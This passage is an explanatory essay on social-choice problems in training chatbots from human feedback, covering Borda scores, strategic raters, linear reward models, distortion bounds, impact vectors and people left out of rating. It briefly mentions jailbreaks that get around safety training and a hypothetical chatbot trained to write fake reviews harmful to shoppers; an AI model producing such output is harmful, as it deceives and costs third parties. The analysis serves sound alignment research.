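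But B wins only because C is in the comparison, even though nobody prefers C to B. Without C, A would beat B by 55 to 45. The same weakness let an inferior model change the order of other models on a leaderboard, and it may be worse for chatbots, which can produce any number of near-copies of one answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. Like the proposal for similar benchmark tasks, this fix depends on the choice of a measure of closeness.

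The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If 36 of the 55 who like A best pretend to rank B last, B's average win rate falls to 54.5% and A gets the highest score. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn of this incentive in general. A single rater among thousands would rarely change a result, so the danger is mainly from groups that can coordinate.

Honest raters can produce a bad result as well. In a hypothetical case from *Distributional Preference Learning*, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. These customers prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users gain slightly, while poorer students may not find out how to pay for college. The reward model can't account for differences in income because its training data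 doesn't include the raters' incomes. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this kind of missing information "hidden context".

One proposed method estimates a range of possible scores for each answer rather than a single score. A wide range is a sign that people disagree, or that they judged by different criteria. The method detected such conflicts in a dataset where some raters had judged how helpful the answers were and others how harmless. Avoiding answers with a wide range also made the reward model much less likely to favour the output of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. But even if the company knows that raters disagree about the Pell Grant, it still has to decide whether to mention it.

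### Losing a unanimous vote

The Borda result assumes that each answer can have its own score. Real reward models must score answers that nobody has rated, so they rely on features that answers share. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study models that multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. They show that Bradley–Terry training and a broad family of similar methods can then fail basic requirements for a voting rule. For example, even when every rater prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer can get the lower score.

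An invented example shows how this happens. Sixty raters like detailed answers and 40 dislike them, but all 100 would like answers to be a little more polite. They make three comparisons:

| Difference between the first answer and the second | Raters who prefer the first |
|---|---|
| 1 more unit of detail | 60 |
| 3 more units of detail, 2 more of politeness | 60 |
| 0.01 more units of politeness | 100 |

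In the second comparison, the extra politeness isn't enough to win over the people who dislike detail, so the vote is still 60 to 40. Fitting the first two rows alone requires a score gap of about 0.41 in each. Detail therefore gets a weight of 0.41 and politeness gets −0.41, because 3 × 0.41 − 2 × 0.41 = 0.41. Adding the third row only changes the politeness weight to about −0.35, since such a small difference has little influence on the fit. The trained chatbot will then tend to give ruder answers, which none of the raters wanted.

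*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) sketches the actual proof, which also relies on two answers that differ by a vanishingly small amount. The proof shows that the failure can happen but not how often, and a difference that small may not matter to anyone. But the example suggests that when people disagree strongly about one feature, the model may misjudge another feature they agree on, and then make the same mistake on answers that differ by a lot.

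Halpern and colleagues report that later work extends the result to more complex reward models. According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), Ge and colleagues adapted a different voting rule that does meet the requirements. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes a training algorithm that produces fewer violations than the usual linear model, but leaves open how to run the algorithm efficiently when there are many answers.

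### How far the average can fall

A method could break these rules occasionally and still serve people well on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how far the average can fall in the worst case. They define a method's distortion as the largest possible value of

best achievable average utility ÷ average utility that the method achieves.

One analysis assumes that every person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that people choose between answers according to the Bradley–Terry model with precision β. At β = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time.

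Suppose 31 of 100 people value answer X at 1 and answer Y at 0, while the other 69 value Y at 0.2 and X at 0. Averaged over all 100 people, the chance of choosing X is about 49%, so Y wins, even though its average utility is 0.138 and X's is 0.31, about 2.25 times as much. Y wins because a person's chance of choosing her favourite levels off as the difference in value grows. A difference of 0.2 raises that chance from 50% to 73%, and a difference of 1 raises it only to 99%.

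Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

which is about 2.5 when β = 5. Without a penalty for leaving the original model, the worst case for reinforcement learning from human feedback grows at least in proportion to β, and at most in proportion to β². With a limit on how far the model may move, it can grow exponentially. It can even be unlimited if the two answers in a pair aren't drawn independently.

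Nash learning from human feedback does better in the worst case. It trains a chatbot so that its answers would win at least half of all comparisons against those of any rival chatbot. For a single prompt, and with no limit on how far the model can move from the original, this produces a maximal lottery. Its distortion is about β/2 for large β, the lowest possible, and this holds even when the model has to stay close to the original. But in the example with 31 and 69 people, it would also choose Y, because Y wins the pairwise vote.

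Distortion is a ratio, so it depends on where zero utility is set, as the percentages in the heart transplant study do. If everyone in that example valued both answers 1 unit more, they would make the same choices, but the ratio would fall from 2.25 to about 1.15. The limit of 1 on everyone's utility also caps trivial and serious stakes at the same level, much as relative utilitarianism does. And these figures are worst cases, so they don't measure how much users of an actual chatbot have lost.

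If half of the raters strongly prefer X and half strongly prefer Y, each answer wins 50% of comparisons, just as it would if every rater were indifferent. Halpern and colleagues survey several ways of using more information. Under certain assumptions about how preferences vary, asking each rater for two comparisons instead of one is enough to tell a divided population from an indifferent one. The time a rater takes to decide may also show how strongly she feels. Other researchers train several reward models for different groups, or adapt one to each user, though this may reinforce the views people already have. Personalisation also doesn't help with a decision that several people must share, such as who gets a kidney.

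### The impact vector

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (August 2026) study shared decisions in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They suppose that a developer already has an estimate of each person's preferences and needs to combine them. In their model, each option has measurable features, and a person's preferences are weights on those features.

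An invented chatbot gets two questions equally often and has two possible answers to each. The answers vary in detail and warmth. Mira gives each feature a weight of 1, while Tom gives detail −2 and warmth 1. The table shows how the first answer differs from the second, and what each person gains from the first:

| Question | Detail | Warmth | Mira's gain | Tom's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | 0 | 2 | −4 |
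| 2 | +1 | −2 | −1 | −4 |

Let α be the list of feature differences for a question and p the probability that the chatbot gives the first answer. The impact vector is

ψ = the average over questions of α × (p − ½).

The impact on a feature measures how much more of that feature the chatbot delivers than it would if it chose between the answers by tossing a coin. If this chatbot always gives the second answer, p − ½ is −½ for both questions. The impact on detail is the average of −1 and −0.5, which is −0.75, and the impact on warmth is the average of 0 and 1, which is 0.5.

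A person's welfare is then the inner product of her weights with the impact vector, which is the sum of each weight times the matching impact. Mira gets 1 × (−0.75) + 1 × 0.5 = −0.25, so she would be better off with the coin. Tom gets −2 × (−0.75) + 1 × 0.5 = 2.

The advantage of this method is that welfare is linear in the impact vector, whereas it depends on the model's parameters in a complicated way. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the achievable impacts form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two achievable impacts is also achievable, and that every impact in this set corresponds to a model. A developer can therefore decide how to distribute the benefits among people and then work back to a chatbot that produces that distribution.

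### Votes, random dictators and limits on harm

Three ways of combining Mira's and Tom's preferences give these results:

| Rule | Impact on detail | Impact on warmth | Mira | Tom | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | −0.75 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 2 | 1.75 |
| Random dictatorship | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Highest sum with nobody below 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Always giving the second answer produces the highest sum, because Tom's objection to detail is stronger than Mira's wish for it. But Mira can exploit this rule by claiming that her weights are 3 and 3. Her reported gain on question 1 then rises from 2 to 6 and outweighs Tom's loss of 4, so the chatbot switches to the detailed answer on that question. This raises her true welfare to 0.75 and lowers Tom's to 0.

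A separate vote on each question prevents this. People report only which answer they prefer. Mira can't gain by lying, because her vote affects only that question and never makes the chatbot less likely to give the answer she votes for. Under random dictatorship, which is one such rule, the chatbot picks a person at random for each question and gives the answer that person prefers. With two people, it gives each answer to question 1 half of the time, and it always gives the second answer to question 2, where they agree.

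Wojtowicz and colleagues show that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback works much like a lottery that picks a random rater for each question and follows her choice. The model has the same impact as this lottery if people ask the same mix of questions in use as in training. Nobody can gain by lying if raters never make mistakes, but when their choices are noisy, a rater can gain by picking her favourite more consistently than she honestly would, since this makes her preference look stronger.

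This result seems to conflict with the earlier example, in which 36 raters who made no mistakes got their way by lying about B. The difference is in how the chatbot uses the scores. In that example it gives the top-scoring answer, so raters can benefit from marking down a rival answer. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a model that chooses between two answers according to the probabilities it has learned. Developers who train hard for high rewards move their chatbot towards always giving the top-scoring answer, so the reassuring result may not apply to them.

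Random dictatorship also ignores how much people care. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible sum, for example when a small group has a very strong preference and nearly everyone else has a weak preference the other way.

The last row of the table sets a limit on harm. Mira reaches 0 if the chatbot gives the detailed answer to question 1 a quarter of the time. Tom then loses 0.5, and the sum falls by 0.25. Counting Mira twice in the sum gives the same solution, because her gain of 2 on question 1 then exactly balances Tom's loss of 4. In general, a limit on harm gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below it. Unlike maximising the position of the worst-off person, it gives no extra protection to people above the limit, though a developer can set the limit at the highest level that everyone can reach.

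### Kidneys, food, chatbots and trolleys

Wojtowicz and colleagues apply these rules to four sets of real choices. In the first, people decided which of two patients should get a kidney, given facts such as years of life gained and years on the waiting list. In the second, 19 stakeholders in 412 Food Rescue, a food-rescue programme, chose which recipients should get donations. In the third, 2,387 people compared language-model answers in the Community Alignment dataset. The fourth comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people choose which of two groups to save in trolley problems.

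| Choices | Welfare lost under random dictatorship | Average majority margin | Choices predicted, linear utility | Choices predicted, with squared terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 15.7% | 0.66 | 87.8% | 89.1% |
| Chatbot answers | 26.0% | 0.60 | 74.5% | 77.3% |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 0.52 | 79.5% | 77.6% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 | 60.1% | 58.6% |

The loss is relative to the highest possible sum. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people on each side of a choice, so 0.66 means people split 83 to 17 on average. The lottery's loss shrinks as people agree more.

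Wojtowicz and colleagues describe these losses as limited, which is true compared with a worst case that has no limit. Still, 42% is a lot to lose to remove the incentive to lie, especially if few people would have lied. Wojtowicz and colleagues also find that people in the kidney and food data mostly want the same things to different degrees, whereas people in the other two datasets often want opposite things. That doesn't fully explain the losses, since random dictatorship loses more in the food data than in the chatbot data.

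In the chatbot data, the highest-sum rule, ordinary pooled training and random dictatorship all leave some people below zero. A limit on harm prevents this but lowers the average, and a stricter limit lowers it more. Most of this loss comes from protecting a small number of people. If one of them were removed from the data, everyone else would gain.

### Testing the assumptions

The table's last two columns come from a test of linear utility, which can't represent diminishing returns. Wojtowicz and colleagues added squared terms to represent them and checked the predictions on choices they had held back. The more flexible model was clearly better only for kidneys, where people had answered hundreds of questions each. When they assumed the flexible model was true and deployed a system based on linear utility, the system lost 1.1% of the possible welfare for kidneys and at most 4.0% in the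 other cases.

This is good evidence that the kidney results don't depend much on linearity. The evidence is weaker for the others. With 45 to 69 choices per person, a flexible model easily fits noise, so its failure to predict better doesn't show that people's utilities are linear.

A more basic problem with the trolley data is that the linear model predicts only 60.1% of choices correctly and often gives a high probability to the wrong one. Its log loss, which penalises confident mistakes, is 1.005, worse than the 0.69 it would get by rating every choice 50–50. The welfare figures for trolley problems therefore rest on poor estimates of what people want, and some of the apparent disagreement may be error in those estimates.

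All the welfare figures also share a baseline, a coin toss between the two options, which hardly anyone would use in practice. If both answers tell a woman with chest pain to wait until Monday and one is politer, a chatbot that always picks the politer answer has a positive effect on her by this measure, even though she would have been better off with neither. Conversely, someone can score below zero with a chatbot that is still far more useful to her than having none.

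As with the triage systems, changing the baseline affects what counts as harm but not which option has the highest sum. If Mira and Tom already have a chatbot that works by random dictatorship, Mira is at 0.25. A limit of 0 would let a developer lower her to 0, whereas a rule that nobody may lose compared with the current chatbot would leave question 1 as it is. The mathematics allows either limit, and Wojtowicz and colleagues mention the status quo as a possible reference point. The status quo is usually the better choice when replacing a system people already use.

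Adding up utilities also requires comparing them between people. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify the addition, but the theorem doesn't supply a common scale. In the data, the scale comes from how consistently people choose. Someone who picks the more detailed answer 95% of the time counts about three times as much in the sum as someone who picks it 73% of the time. The first person may care more, or may just be following a simple rule while the second thinks about each case.

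### People who never rate

Suppose X and Y, the two answers that divided the 100 raters, are responses to a request for help with online reviews. Y consists of convincing fake reviews, which leave each of 100 shoppers 2 units worse off than X would. Among the raters, the sum favours Y by 60, but with the shoppers included it favours X by 140. The shoppers never rate anything, so the pooled chance of choosing X remains 46%. The Borda count, Nash learning and random dictatorship can't correct this, because they all use the same raters' comparisons. A limit on harm to raters wouldn't protect the shoppers either.

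Adding raters helps only if they come from the right population. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that when raters are a random sample of everyone who matters, the expected welfare lost through sampling shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of raters, so quadrupling that number would halve the upper bound on the loss. But if the sample contains only people who write reviews, enlarging it just gives a more precise estimate of what those people want.

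The kidney and trolley data also leave out the people with the most at stake. In the kidney data, "welfare" measures how well an allocation matches the respondents' views about who should get the organ. A patient's death on the waiting list affects the total only through those views. A limit on harm protects respondents from allocations they dislike, but doesn't guarantee any patient a chance of a kidney. This may be a reasonable way to measure public opinion about a policy, but the 15.7% doesn't measure a loss of health or life.

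The method can count people who give no ratings. A developer could add the shoppers to the sum, or set a limit on harm to them, if someone estimated their weights from other evidence, such as complaints or a survey. Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open who should make such choices, and note that selecting raters for ordinary training already involves making them.

Raters also see only the options that a developer gives them. Bachmann and colleagues point out that stakeholders typically aren't the annotators, and that they may have views on which labels to collect, which data to use and whether anyone should build the system. A shopper might want the chatbot to refuse to write reviews, but even a shopper who became a rater couldn't express that preference if both answers in every comparison contained a review.
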